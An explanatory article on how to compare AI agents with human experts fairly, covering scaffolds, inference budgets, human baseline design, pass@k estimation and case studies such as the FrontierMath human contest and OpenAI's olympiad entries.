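# Comparing AI agents with human experts fairly: attempts, scaffolds, time and cost

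## Deciding what the comparison is meant to show

Researchers, companies and governments compare AI agents with human experts to learn which kinds of skilled work the agents can do. Usually, people with the relevant skills and an agent attempt the same tasks, and somebody scores both sets of results by the same rules. A headline such as "AI outperforms experts" leaves out most of what a reader needs to know about what happened: how many tries each side had, what software surrounded the model, how long each side worked and what the work cost.

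### Model, scaffold and budget

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. It reads and writes in tokens, which are pieces of text about as long as a short word or part of a longer one. On its own it can only answer, so to let it act, developers add tools such as memory, a computer interface and a web browser, and code that connects them to the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls these tools and this code "scaffolding"; many engineers say "harness". An agent is the model and the scaffold together. When an agent fixes a software bug, for example, the scaffold sends the model the bug report, the model writes a command, and the scaffold runs it and returns the output. This loop repeats until the model submits an answer or the scaffold stops it.

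Nobody can test the model in an agent by itself. According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model working together. Hugging Face's glossary, *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right*, gives the formula "Agent = Model + Harness" and adds that two products built on the same model can feel completely different to use.

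An agent's score also depends on its budget of inference compute, the computation a model uses while it works on a task, which evaluators often count in tokens. An agent with a larger budget can test its work, notice a mistake and start again. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six models on five hard benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) with far larger budgets than usual. They concluded that scores depend on the protocol as well as on the model. An evaluation therefore always tests a model, a scaffold and a budget together, and changing any of the three can change the score.

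A human baseline, the measured performance of people on the same tasks, also depends on the tools and time those people had. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of judgement in designing AI experiments, recruited 24 people with research experience in the areas of its tasks and paid each of them to spend 4 to 16 hours reading up on the field beforehand. At least two people attempted each task, under the same limits on computation and clock time and with the same AI model to write their code. *TasteVal* used the best human attempt at each task as the expert baseline. An agent that scores below this baseline has done worse than the best of at least two well-prepared specialists, but may still be better than a typical one.

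### Two score curves

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, has reviewed the ways of measuring their ability, and its review starts from a pair of functions:

- s_A(x), the score the agent reaches after spending x
- s_H(x), the score the human reaches after spending x

The score can be the speed-up of a program, the share of tasks completed or the probability of completing one task. The resource used, x, can be measured in money, time or tokens, but the unit must be the same for the agent and the human, so in practice tokens are usable only if they are converted into dollars.

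The invented figures below show why x matters so much. An expert costs $100 an hour. The agent runs many experiments in parallel and costs $1,000 an hour. The task is scored from 0 to 100.

| Money spent | Expert's hours | Expert's score, s_H | Agent's hours | Agent's score, s_A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $100 | 1 | 10 | 0.1 | 30 |
| $1,000 | 10 | 50 | 1 | 45 |
| $10,000 | 100 | 85 | 10 | 60 |

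With $100 each, the agent wins 30 to 10. With $1,000 each, the expert wins 50 to 45, and with $10,000 each, the expert wins 85 to 60. If each gets ten hours instead, the agent wins 60 to 50, because it spends ten times as much money as the expert. All of these results come from one pair of curves, and a reporter could honestly print any of them. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a proposal for testing agents in engineering work, gives the general rule that equal clock time does not mean equal resources, since the number of workers, computer time, tokens and human attention can all differ.

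Evaluators have measured crossings like the one in the table. According to METR (2026), agents currently beat people at low budgets and fall behind at high ones. It cites two benchmarks of AI research work, RE-Bench (2024) and PaperBench (2025), whose human and agent curves cross. METR calls the budget at the crossing the expenditure horizon. It expects agents to eventually lead at every budget, at which point the curves would no longer cross.

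Any such curve depends partly on what the worker expects, because someone with a week starts differently from someone with a day. METR therefore recommends telling both sides their budget and the scoring rule in advance. Also, x should include every cost, such as the price of running experiments, not only wages or tokens.

Published comparisons often don't say how much time the human participants were given. *HumanVQA* (2026) includes an audit of 101 reports on benchmarks for models that handle images as well as text. Of these, 49 gave a human baseline, and only one of the 49 stated a time constraint for the participants. Nearly all of the other 48 give a human score, but readers can't place it on a curve of performance against time.

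### Four claims inside "expert-level"

Suppose an expert has reached some score on a task, and call it s*. The statement that an agent is "expert-level" on that task can carry at least four different claims:

- Reach: the agent gets to s* at some cost, however large.
- Equal time: the agent gets to s* within the hours the expert took.
- Equal money: the agent gets to s* for what the expert's work cost.
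- First-try reliability: a single run of the agent, with nobody picking the best of several, gets to s* nearly every time.

In the table, the expert scores 50 after ten hours. The agent scores higher with a budget of $10,000, so the reach claim is true. It does so within ten hours, so the equal-time claim is also true. The equal-money claim is false, because the expert's work cost $1,000 and the agent scores only 45 with that budget. The table doesn't show how reliable the agent is. An average of 60 could come from an agent that scores 60 on every run, or from one that scores 100 on six runs out of ten and 0 on the rest.

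An agent that succeeds within the expert's time or money has shown reach, but it can have reach without succeeding within either limit. A single genuine success establishes reach, while a failure counts against it only up to the budget the evaluators allowed. The agent in the table has not matched the expert's hundred-hour score of 85, but its score was still rising at $10,000 and nobody has tried $100,000. McFadyen and colleagues note that when performance is still climbing at the edge of the tested range, the evaluation has measured only part of what the agent could achieve under that protocol.

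METR publishes a "time horizon" for new models, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the figure measures how difficult the tasks are, based on how long they take humans. It is not an equal-time comparison, though it can sound like one. A horizon of eight hours does not mean that the agent worked for eight hours, or that it can work alone for that long.

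Reliability needs its own measure because results over repeated attempts depend on whether one success is enough or every attempt must succeed. Anthropic contrasts pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, with pass^k, the chance that all k do. If attempts are independent, an agent that succeeds on 75% of them has a pass@3 of about 98% and a pass^3 of about 42%. Going from 95% to 100% can also be worth far more than going from 40% to 45%. For work where that is true, METR suggests counting "nines", −log₁₀(1 − p) for a success rate p, so that 90% scores 1 and 99% scores 2.

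### Which decision needs which claim

Several AI companies have written policies that call for stronger safeguards once a model can do certain dangerous things. If the worry is misuse, the reach claim usually matters most, measured at a budget a plausible attacker could afford. McFadyen and colleagues want both ends of the curve because the expensive end indicates what well-resourced actors could achieve, and the cheap end indicates how many other people could do the same. An agent that fails nineteen times out of twenty may still be dangerous if its user can recognise the one success and loses nothing from the failures. But if a failed attempt would alert the defenders, first-try reliability also matters.

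These policies also set a threshold for AI that automates AI research. Showing that an agent can do the work regardless of cost is little evidence that this threshold has been met, because a laboratory has no reason to use the agent if its own staff can get the same result more cheaply. METR puts the bar at the point where people no longer overtake agents as budgets grow, across the whole range of frontier AI research, which means the equal-money claim must hold at every budget. Many of the companies' own definitions of automated research would apply once agents reached that point.

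An employer deciding whether to buy agent labour needs a comparison at equal cost and, for most jobs, a measure of reliability. METR prefers money to time as the scale because money is what a laboratory trades off when it chooses between human and agent work. The agent's cost should include tokens and, if an expert must read every output and repair the bad ones, the expert's hours. How much reliability to require depends on the use. Anthropic suggests pass@k for a tool where one good result is enough, and pass^k where customers expect the same behaviour every time.

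Scientific ranking is harder to support with a single claim. To find out which of two models is more capable, researchers should compare them at matched budgets over a wide shared range, as McFadyen and colleagues recommend, because the order can change with the budget. *TML-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on data-science contests, runs every contest with time budgets of 240, 600 and 1,200 seconds, on the grounds that producing a quick baseline and improving it step by step are different capabilities. Ranking AI against people also requires choosing which people to compare it with. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) attributes some of the contradictory headlines about AI and human ability to the choice of tasks and the sample of humans. It proposes placing AI systems on a scale built from the whole distribution of human performance, instead of comparing them with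 one point called "average person" or "expert".

### Two opposite errors

A careless comparison can make the agent look better than it is, most commonly by giving it extra tries and reporting only the best. Kapoor and colleagues (2025), whom METR quotes, point to AlphaCode, an early program-writing system, whose accuracy rose from close to zero on one try to over 15% with 1,000 retries and over 30% with a million. The last figure shows what the system can achieve with enough tries, but comparing it with the score of a person who had one afternoon is misleading. Human engineering is easier to overlook. If a team spends months building and tuning a scaffold for one contest, part of the agent's score is due to the team's work. *Between Spark and Silicon* similarly criticizes studies that treat human review as free. Matching the hours can also obscure a difference in cost. In the table, ten hours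 of the agent's time cost ten times as much as ten hours of the expert's.

The opposite error is to give an agent too small a budget and then conclude that it is weak. McFadyen and colleagues object that many evaluations allow a modest number of tokens and one submission, which they compare to testing a human expert under severe time pressure. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, raising the usual allowance tenfold increased scores by about 12 percentage points on average, though the gain varied widely between models. Scores on other benchmarks barely changed, so a low score on a small budget is sometimes fair, but evaluators can't tell until someone has tried a larger budget.

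Cognitive scientists have long distinguished competence, the underlying capacity, from performance, how that capacity shows on one occasion under particular constraints. For example, a child may fail a reasoning test because the question confused her. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies the distinction to AI and describes two mistakes: reading human-like abilities into a machine's output too easily, and dismissing an ability because the machine shows it in an unfamiliar way or misses a standard that people would miss too. It also gives an example of unequal treatment, in which the human participants get instructions and practice trials and the model gets neither.

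Both distortions can occur in one experiment. In 2026 METR set agents to work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as little time as possible. The agents' best-so-far scores overstated their progress, because training times vary from run to run and a lucky measurement counts as an improvement. When METR re-tested the final programs from two older models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, the apparent gains vanished. The costs, on the other hand, made the agents look worse. METR's scaffold gave them constant access to a large set of processors, and experiments made up roughly 70 to 90% of the bill in most runs, so a more economical set-up would probably have achieved the same improvements for much less money. METR judged that correcting for this would not dramatically change the budget at which people overtook the agents. It could make that judgement only because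 it had recorded the whole curve of scores against spending.

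## Building the human baseline

The human baseline depends on the people evaluators manage to recruit, often called baseliners, and the conditions those people work under. Choices about either can change the baseline by more than the gap between agent and human that the evaluators want to measure.

### Who counts as an expert

Most evaluators define an expert by credentials. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of AI models on biology tasks relevant to biosecurity, required a doctorate in molecular biology, computational biology or a similar field, or equivalent work in industry. Applicants also needed a year of experience in molecular biology or cloning and two years of Python programming. *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (2026), which tests how well models use protein design software, drew its baseline from 11 researchers with a doctorate or at least five years of equivalent experience. The organisers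 preferred people who had worked with such software, but only seven of the 11 had. An agent that outscores the other four may have beaten people who were still learning the programs.

Experts' credentials strengthen a human baseline only when they fit the questions. *SciPredict* (2026) asks models to predict the outcomes of experiments in biology, chemistry and physics. Nearly three quarters of its human participants held doctorates, and the organisers matched each person's specialty to the subfields of the questions. Without this matching, a low human score might only show that people had answered questions outside their field. Like the models, the participants answered once unaided, then again after reading background notes on the task.

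Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022) add in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* that baseliners should not come from the research team, because its members have fixed ideas about how to do the task. They also criticise published comparisons that omit the number of participants or their skill level. One image-classification study based a claim of superhuman performance on a comparison with a single human annotator.

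### Pay, preparation and tools

How people are paid affects how long they keep trying. ABC-Bench's baseliners earned $200 for each finished task and had at most five hours for it. Finishing in one hour therefore paid $200 an hour, while using all five paid $40, so the scheme rewarded stopping early. *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (2026), a test of office work that records how long people take, also rewards speed, but only after an expert has checked the quality of the work. If it fails the check, the person must revise it, and the extra time counts towards the total.

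An agent's developers have usually connected and tested its tools before the timed attempt begins. Baseliners who meet an unfamiliar system spend part of their time learning to use it, so their scores understate their skill. TasteVal partly addressed this by paying for hours of reading beforehand. ABLE reformatted the agent's instructions to make them easy for people to read, and gave participants a cloud computer with design software already installed. Cowley and colleagues recommend a small pilot study, which can show whether people understand the task, whether the pay is fair and whether technical faults are lowering the scores.

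A human baseline means something different if the baseliners could use AI. ABLE's participants could not use AI assistants, and they installed browser extensions that block AI-generated search results. ABC-Bench also banned AI assistants, and enforced the ban by taking screenshots of people's work and comparing their submissions with answers from AI models. TasteVal let baseliners use a model to write their code, but they had to design and interpret the experiments themselves.

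A comparison with unaided experts shows whether an agent outperforms human skill alone under the test conditions. This matters to a scientist measuring what models can do, but it is less useful to an employer, because many professionals now work with AI. *AI in math*, a tracking page by the research organisation Epoch AI, reports that the share of new mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August. If an agent beats experts who had the same model, the experts' involvement added nothing on those tasks, which is much closer to what an employer wants to know. Evaluators who can afford it should test experts both with and without the model.

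### The yardstick, and a contest in mathematics

Evaluators must combine the participants' scores into a single baseline. The average falls if a few people give up early, while the median is the middle person's score, however extreme the others are. The best score depends on how many people took part. If n people are drawn at random from a large population, the best of them ranks, on average, above a fraction n/(n + 1) of that population, so the best of two is at about the 67th percentile and the best of eight at about the 89th. Evaluators can also count the tasks that at least one person solved, a number that can rise but not fall as more people join.

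A contest Epoch AI held in 2025 shows how much this choice matters. Its FrontierMath benchmark had no human baseline at the time. The announcement, *FrontierMath competition*, offered every participant at least $150 and the top performers a share of a $10,000 prize pool. About forty people, a mix of outstanding undergraduates and specialists, formed eight teams of four or five and had 4.5 hours for 23 problems. They could search the internet and write code, but could not use generative AI or contact anyone outside their team. The teams competed against o4-mini-medium, then the strongest model on the benchmark, which had one attempt at each problem.

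Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* gives several human scores. The scores in the last two rows of the table are weighted to match the full benchmark's mix of difficulty.

| Human yardstick | Humans | Model | Higher score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average team | 19% | 22% | Model |
| Top of the teams' usual range | 26% | 22% | Humans |
| Problems solved by at least one team | 35% | 22% | Humans |
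| Average team, reweighted | about 30% | about 37% | Model |
| Solved by at least one team, reweighted | 52% | about 37% | Humans |

The model solved five problems and the average team solved between four and five. With only 23 problems, a score of 22% has a standard error of about 9 points, so the model's three-point lead means very little. Epoch AI calls the two roughly on par.

Neither the average nor the combined score is quite fair. The contest had problems from four advanced fields, and no team had a specialist in all four, so the average probably understates what a fully staffed team could do. The combined score favors humans because it gives them eight tries at each problem and the model only one. Epoch AI estimates that a fair human score on these problems is between 20% and 30%, and the model scored 22%. For a fair comparison with the combined score, the model would also need repeated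 runs. Epoch AI later did this with GPT-5, running it 32 times on FrontierMath to find out which problems it could solve at least once, as Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* describes.

A combined score also doesn't describe any actual mathematician or team. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* calls the bias of scoring nonhuman performance against an inflated idea of human competence "anthropofabulation", a term from a 2013 paper by Buckner. A reporter who presented 35% as what mathematicians can normally do would be making this mistake.

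About 70% of the contest problems were at research level, compared with 40% of the full benchmark, so Epoch AI adjusted for the difference and got a human average of about 30%. The same adjustment gives the model a predicted score of about 37%, but its measured score on the full benchmark was 19%. Comparing the adjusted human score with the model's measured score therefore puts humans ahead by 30% to 19%, while adjusting both scores puts the model ahead by 37% to 30%. Epoch AI doubts that the adjustment is sound and suggests that the easier contest problems may have been unusually easy for their level.

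The organisers had also chosen problems to suit the participants. Seven needed little background, and the other sixteen matched the participants' specialties. Epoch AI wanted to compare reasoning rather than breadth of knowledge, in which no human mathematician can match a model. The choice is defensible, but the human baseline would have been lower on a random sample of FrontierMath problems.

The prizes also used a different scoring rule from the published results. Teams earned two points for an advanced problem, one for a general problem, and an extra point for each field in which they solved anything, whereas the published percentages count all problems equally. A team that solved one advanced problem in a new field instead of two general problems in fields it had already covered improved its chance of a prize but got a lower published percentage. Evaluators can avoid this by paying people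 according to the score they intend to publish.

### Unequal constraints

The distinction between competence and performance is a more general reason to consider working conditions. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that a difference in behaviour supports a conclusion about underlying ability only if researchers first deal with the constraints that affect one side more than the other. He calls comparisons that do this "species-fair" and describes three ways to make them, illustrating each with an experiment on image recognition.

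Researchers can give a machine human limits. Tiny changes to a picture that people don't notice can make an image classifier mistake a cat for a dog. Elsayed and colleagues put a model of the human retina in front of several classifiers and searched for changes that still fooled the classifiers. Those changes also fooled people who saw the pictures briefly. Part of the original difference between people and classifiers therefore came from the eye, which did not pass the tiny changes on to the brain.

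Researchers can also give people the same limits as machines. Some classifiers confidently label a meaningless pattern "crossword puzzle", which is less absurd given that they must choose from a fixed list. When Zhou and Firestone showed people such patterns with a few labels from the list, people agreed with the machine more often than chance.

A fair test sometimes needs different materials for each side. People can recognise an object from a small patch of a photograph, but their accuracy drops sharply once the patch shrinks below a critical size. Funke and colleagues found the same sharp drop in classifiers when they selected the patches for the machines. Earlier researchers had tested classifiers on patches selected in experiments on people, saw accuracy decline gradually, and took this for a deep difference between people and machines.

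Firestone accepts that some differences between people and machines remain under fair conditions. Kim and colleagues trained nine image networks to judge whether two shapes were the same, a task that people find trivial, and all nine stayed at or near chance. Firestone treats this failure as a real difference because none of the usual constraints explained it.

The argument applies to people as much as to machines. A mathematician who runs out of time, or a biologist who cannot find a file, may have competence that the test failed to measure. But removing every constraint is right only when the claim is about competence. An employer wants to know what staff produce in a normal working day, with its tiredness and interruptions, and a baseline collected under ideal conditions would be too high for that. Cowley and colleagues similarly say that researchers should usually keep fatigue out of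 a comparison, unless they want to know whether a machine does better on tiring work.

Their framework has three principles: design the task around the differences between human and machine cognition, give both sides matched trials, and follow good practice in psychology. They tried it on one-shot learning, the ability to recognise a new kind of object after one example. Participants and a classifier learned five classes of object from five examples per class, and a sixth from a single example. The objects were computer-generated shapes that nobody had seen before, and the classes were named with letters so that language gave people no help. Blurred reminder images meant that people didn't have to memorise everything. After data-quality checks, 134 people remained, each paid about $15 an hour, and every trial had 50 responses.

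On hard trials, the classifier scored 80% on the classes with five examples and people scored 72%. On the new class, people scored 70% and the classifier 37%. An overall average would have hidden both results. The large sample made the human figures accurate to within about a percentage point. The design may still have made the task too easy for participants, as Cowley and colleagues concede, because they could have compared each new object directly with the blurred reminders instead of learning the classes.

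### What two experts per task can support

A study can afford fifty people per trial when a trial takes seconds, but its budget may allow only two when a task takes a specialist half a day. *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent can do the work of an applied scientist, who interviews a business user and then builds an AI system for jobs such as checking invoices. Two people who had not written any of the tasks attempted each of the seven, with a soft limit of four hours. They could use the coding assistant Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that the agent in the comparison ran on, so the study in effect compares a model in a scaffold with a person who has that model's help.

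Srivastava and colleagues report both human scores for every task, so readers can choose which to compare with the agent's. On a scale from 0 to 1, the agent averages 0.54 over the seven tasks. The human average is 0.58 using both scores, 0.66 using only the better score for each task, and 0.49 using only the worse. The agent beats the better human score on one task, the human average on three, and the worse score on four. The agent's figure is the mean of three successful builds and omits any that failed, whereas the benchmark's main score counts a failed build as zero.

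Two people's scores on a single task tell us very little about experts in general. On the task of turning recorded customer calls into structured records, the two people scored 0.45 and 0.74. With two scores, the standard error of the average is half the gap between them, here 0.145. Two scores also give such a poor estimate of the spread that a conventional 95% confidence interval extends 12.7 standard errors in each direction. That is plus or minus 1.84 on a scale only one unit long, so the average of 0.60 is useless as an estimate of what a typical applied scientist would score.

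Across all seven tasks, the human average exceeds the agent's by 0.04, with a 95% interval of roughly −0.10 to 0.18 calculated from the published scores. This makes a very large difference between the two sides unlikely on tasks of this kind, but leaves open which side is ahead. Srivastava and colleagues likewise conclude that neither side is consistently ahead. Even one person can show that a task is possible, as the person who scored 0.74 on the customer calls did under the study's conditions. But two people are too few to estimate the median expert's score or to support a claim that the agent beats 80% of professionals.

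Small samples are less of a problem when the gap between experts and models is large, as long as the design is sound. *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026) contains 413 questions about business decisions in Europe, collected from 47 experienced practitioners. For 33 of the questions, the practitioner who wrote the question also wrote an ideal answer, and two other experts graded it without knowing that a human had written it. An answer counted as solving a question if it averaged at least 3 out of 5 for quality and met at least 60% of the requirements on a checklist. The experts' answers solved 92.4% of the 33 questions, while the best model, Claude Fable 5, solved 56.9% of all 413.

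Chance can't plausibly explain a gap of 35 points, even with only 33 questions. The smaller set does not seem to have been easier either, because Fable 5's average quality score was 4.15 on 32 questions with expert answers and 4.14 on the whole set. The bigger problem is that each expert answered a question whose checklist they had written. Experts met 94.9% of the checklist requirements and Fable 5 met 61.9%, but their scores for general quality, where knowing the checklist helps less, were much closer, at 4.33 and 4.14. The question writers had also revised their questions, about thirty times on average, until a smaller model met no more than 60% of the requirements, while nobody filtered the questions for being hard for people.

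The graders' preferences are better evidence that the experts' answers were stronger. The graders ranked the expert's answer above all six models' answers on 74% of the questions, even though they had the same checklists. Arnal and colleagues have shown that practitioners can write answers to their own questions that other practitioners prefer to a model's. To measure how well a typical practitioner would do, the study would need a second expert to answer each question without seeing the checklist.

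### What to report

Readers can make corrections like these only if evaluators describe what they did, and most don't. The reports in the *HumanVQA* audit omitted other details besides time limits. Of the 49 with a human baseline, 28 did not give the number of participants, and only one gave the screen resolution. The researchers stress that this is a gap in documentation and that the original studies may have been careful.

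Their own experiment shows why such gaps matter. They asked people questions about pictures under four viewing conditions. Accuracy was 67% when people glimpsed a picture for 80 milliseconds before reading the question, and 81% when they read the question first and looked for as long as they liked. Of 20 models, 13 beat the first score and six beat the second. On V*, a benchmark that depends on small details, the published human accuracy was 99%, but participants reached only 61% even in the best condition. The comparison is approximate because the experiment used a sample of the questions with fewer answer options. The researchers suspect that some details were too small to see on a screen without zoom.

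*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. Its requirements for human baselines would suit most other fields.

| Subject | Minimum | For full credit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | Number and qualifications | How the evaluators recruited them, and any likely bias |
| Scores | Suitable summary statistics | Uncertainty, reasons for the choice of statistic, differences from the AI's test |
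| Conditions | Time allowed and resources available | How the evaluators motivated people, and how long a typical question took |

The reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues requires evaluators without a human baseline to explain why and offer another point of comparison. McCaslin and colleagues point out that poorly motivated or poorly equipped participants lower the baseline, which can make a model look more dangerous than it is. Because the standard covers only reporting, a weak baseline can still earn full credit if the evaluators describe it honestly.

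Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to reports on three leading models. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's scores with those of earlier Gemini models but not with those of human experts. Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications and found that the model was ahead of the experts on three of six benchmarks and plausibly level on the rest. On one of the six, a virology test, the experts had taken a harder version that required them to find every correct answer, while the model had to pick only one. OpenAI's o3 scored 59% on the easier version and 44% on the harder one.

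## Counting attempts and submissions

Once evaluators have a human baseline, they must decide how many tries each side gets, but "try" can mean several things. A sample is one candidate answer that a model generates, whether or not anyone looks at it. An attempt is one independent run at a task from the start, and a submission is one answer handed in for scoring. A contestant in a programming contest might make one attempt at a problem, abandon three ideas on paper and submit two programs. An AI system might generate 10,000 programs and also submit two, and the scoreboard would show two submissions for each.

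### The chance of at least one success

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success, pass@k, is therefore

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Evaluators don't know p, so they could run n attempts, count c successes, and use c/n in the formula instead. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) showed in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* that the resulting estimate is too low on average. For example, when p = 0.2 and k = 3, the true value is 0.49, but estimates from ten attempts average 0.45. The formula flattens as p rises, so an unluckily low count lowers the estimate by more than an equally lucky high count raises it. The gap remains even when n is more than five times k. Because the gap shrinks as n grows, a laboratory could make its model look better just by running more attempts.

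Chen and colleagues proposed an estimator without this bias:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, and the fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain only failures. With ten attempts, two successes and k = 3, there are 120 groups, 56 of which contain only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 56/120, or 0.53. If fewer than k attempts failed, every group contains a success and the estimate is 1. The same batch of attempts can be used to estimate pass@k for several values of k. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of computing pass@1, pass@10 and pass@100 from the same 200 samples.

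The estimator works only if the attempts are independent. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticises evaluations that set n to the number of test cases a single submission faces. They count a program that passes eight of its ten tests as eight successes in ten attempts, when it is one failed attempt. Repeated attempts by one person are not independent either, because the person remembers the earlier failures. Evaluators therefore have to recruit several people, and p is then the success rate of a randomly chosen expert.

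Suppose an agent succeeds at a task on 20% of its attempts and human experts succeed on 60% of theirs.

| Tries | Agent, p = 0.2 | Humans, p = 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.89 | more than 0.99 |

With one try each, the humans lead by 0.60 to 0.20. If the agent gets ten tries and the humans still get one, the agent leads by 0.89 to 0.60. If the humans get three tries against the agent's ten, they lead again, by 0.94 to 0.89. The agent needs five tries to overtake one human try, and 13 to overtake three.

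The stricter measure, pass^k, is the probability that all k attempts succeed, which equals p^k. Evaluators can estimate it without bias as C(c, k) / C(n, k). Over three attempts, it is 0.008 for the agent and 0.22 for the humans. The humans are therefore 27 times as likely to succeed on all three attempts, though only three times as likely to succeed on one.

All of these figures are for one task, and a benchmark contains many. Suppose the agent's average of 0.2 comes from a benchmark on which it succeeds 40% of the time on half the tasks and never on the other half. Ten tries solve nearly all of the first half and none of the second, so the true pass@10 is 0.50, and more tries cannot raise the score past that. Putting the average into the formula gives 0.89. Using the average also understates pass^k. The true value for three tries is 0.032, four times the value calculated from the average.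 Estimating each task separately and then averaging the estimates avoids both errors. Evaluators who publish the number of successes on every task let readers check this.

### Who picks the winner

"Best-of-k" means running k attempts and keeping the best one. On a task with only success and failure, best-of-k equals pass@k if the true score is used to choose. Outside a test, nobody has the true score, so a selector, which can be a person, a program or another model, has to choose. If the selector finds a correct answer with probability s whenever there is one, the chance of submitting a correct answer is s × pass@k. The agent in the example has a pass@10 of 0.89. If s is 0.5, it submits a correct answer 45% of the time, which is worse than one human try. If the selector picks at random, the chance drops to 20%, the same as with a single attempt.

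Majority voting selects an answer from many attempts with little extra compute. It suits problems with a short final answer, such as a number, because correct attempts agree while wrong ones often differ. It fails when correct answers are rare or when many attempts make the same mistake. Correct programs can be written in different ways, so voting on programs requires running them and comparing their outputs.

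Retries are therefore most useful when answers are quick to check. A computer can run a program against tests in seconds, and proof-checking software can do the same for a formal proof. No equivalent exists for a business strategy, so an expert has to read each draft. If one draft in five is good, the expert reads five on average to find one, which adds to the cost per success. A ten-try score on a coding benchmark may be close to what a user with good tests would get, but the same score on strategy memos would leave out most of the work, which is reading drafts to find a good one.

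### OpenAI at the informatics olympiad

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is a programming contest for school students. In 2024, contestants had ten hours for six problems and could make up to 50 submissions per problem. The judges score each problem in parts, called subtasks, and contestants keep their best score on each subtask. Human contestants therefore also get the best of up to 50 attempts, selected by official score.

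OpenAI entered o1-ioi, a version of its reasoning model o1 with extra training in programming. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how it worked. The system generated 10,000 candidate programs for each subtask (one passage gives 10,000 for each problem, a much smaller total). It also wrote random test inputs and programs to check that they were valid, and kept an input if at least 75% of the checking programs accepted it. It then ran the candidate programs on 256 of these inputs and grouped those with identical outputs.

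A reranking step scored each program using a learned estimate of quality, with deductions for errors on the generated inputs and for failing the public example tests. A cluster's score was the average of its programs' scores, minus a penalty for each program already submitted from it. OpenAI had tuned the weights by simulating submissions on problems from earlier olympiads. The system rotated through the subtasks, starting with the hardest, and submitted the top program from the top cluster each time. It stopped submitting to a subtask once it had full marks there.

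With 50 submissions per problem, o1-ioi scored 213 out of 600 points, which put it at the 49th percentile of the competition. Submitting 50 programs at random would have scored 156 on average, so the selector added 57 points. When OpenAI raised the limit to 10,000 submissions per problem and used no selection, the model scored 362.14, just above the gold-medal line of about 360. The programs needed for that score were already among those the model had written, but the 50 chosen for each problem didn't include all of them.

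The 362 points are good evidence of what o1-ioi can achieve with 10,000 submissions, but they don't make it a gold medallist, because no human contestant had that many. It is easy to omit this condition when citing the result. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by other researchers, says o1-ioi achieved gold by generating up to 10,000 solutions and filtering them. But with filtering and the contest's submission limit, o1-ioi scored 213.

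OpenAI also simulated contests on Codeforces, a website that rates competitive programmers. The model's rating was 1807, better than 93% of competitors. Discarding every program that failed the public tests raised the rating to 2092 (96th percentile), and the full selection procedure raised it to 2214 (98th percentile), so most of the gain came from the simple filter. Human contestants can run the public tests before they submit, so 1807 probably understates the model's ability relative to theirs. An early version of the next model, o3, reached 2724 without any selection procedure designed for coding.

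OpenAI later tested o3 on the 2024 olympiad problems. It generated 1,024 programs per problem and submitted the 50 that had used the most computation, which kept it within the contest's submission limit. It scored 395.64, above the gold-medal threshold. o3 now did some of the checking within each sample, often by writing a slow but reliable program and comparing its outputs with those of a faster one. OpenAI ran the test after the contest, but the contest took place after the model's training data ended, and OpenAI searched for leaked problems.

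### Open-weight models and later olympiads

These results are now out of date. Vals AI's *IOI* (2026), a public leaderboard, listed Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra as tied at 100% on its olympiad problems on 19 November 2026, at $5.31 and $6.50 per test. The contests in between are still useful because some teams published how many samples they generated.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad*, OpenAI's system came sixth against 330 human contestants in 2025. It reports that the system had the same limits on time and submissions as the contestants, and that OpenAI trained no model specially for the event. Samadi and colleagues point out that OpenAI disclosed neither its method nor its computing budget. They set out to reach gold with a method anyone could inspect, using gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights are free to download.

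Samadi and colleagues' system generated 5,000 programs for each of 39 subtasks, or 195,000 in all, but could make at most 50 submissions per problem, or 300 in all. Like o1-ioi, it clustered programs by their outputs. It then held a tournament in which the model compared programs from two clusters at a time and chose the better one. Each cluster played ten matches, and the system submitted programs from the clusters with the most wins first. Samadi and colleagues also tried other selectors on the same programs, with the same submission limit.

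| Selector | Score out of 600 |
| --- | --- |
| Longest reasoning | 277 |
| Largest cluster | 300 |
| Random choice | 300 |
| Majority vote on outputs | 314 |
| Tournament, with a random program representing each cluster | 406 |
| Tournament, ranked by average score | 441 |
| Tournament, ranked by wins | 447 |

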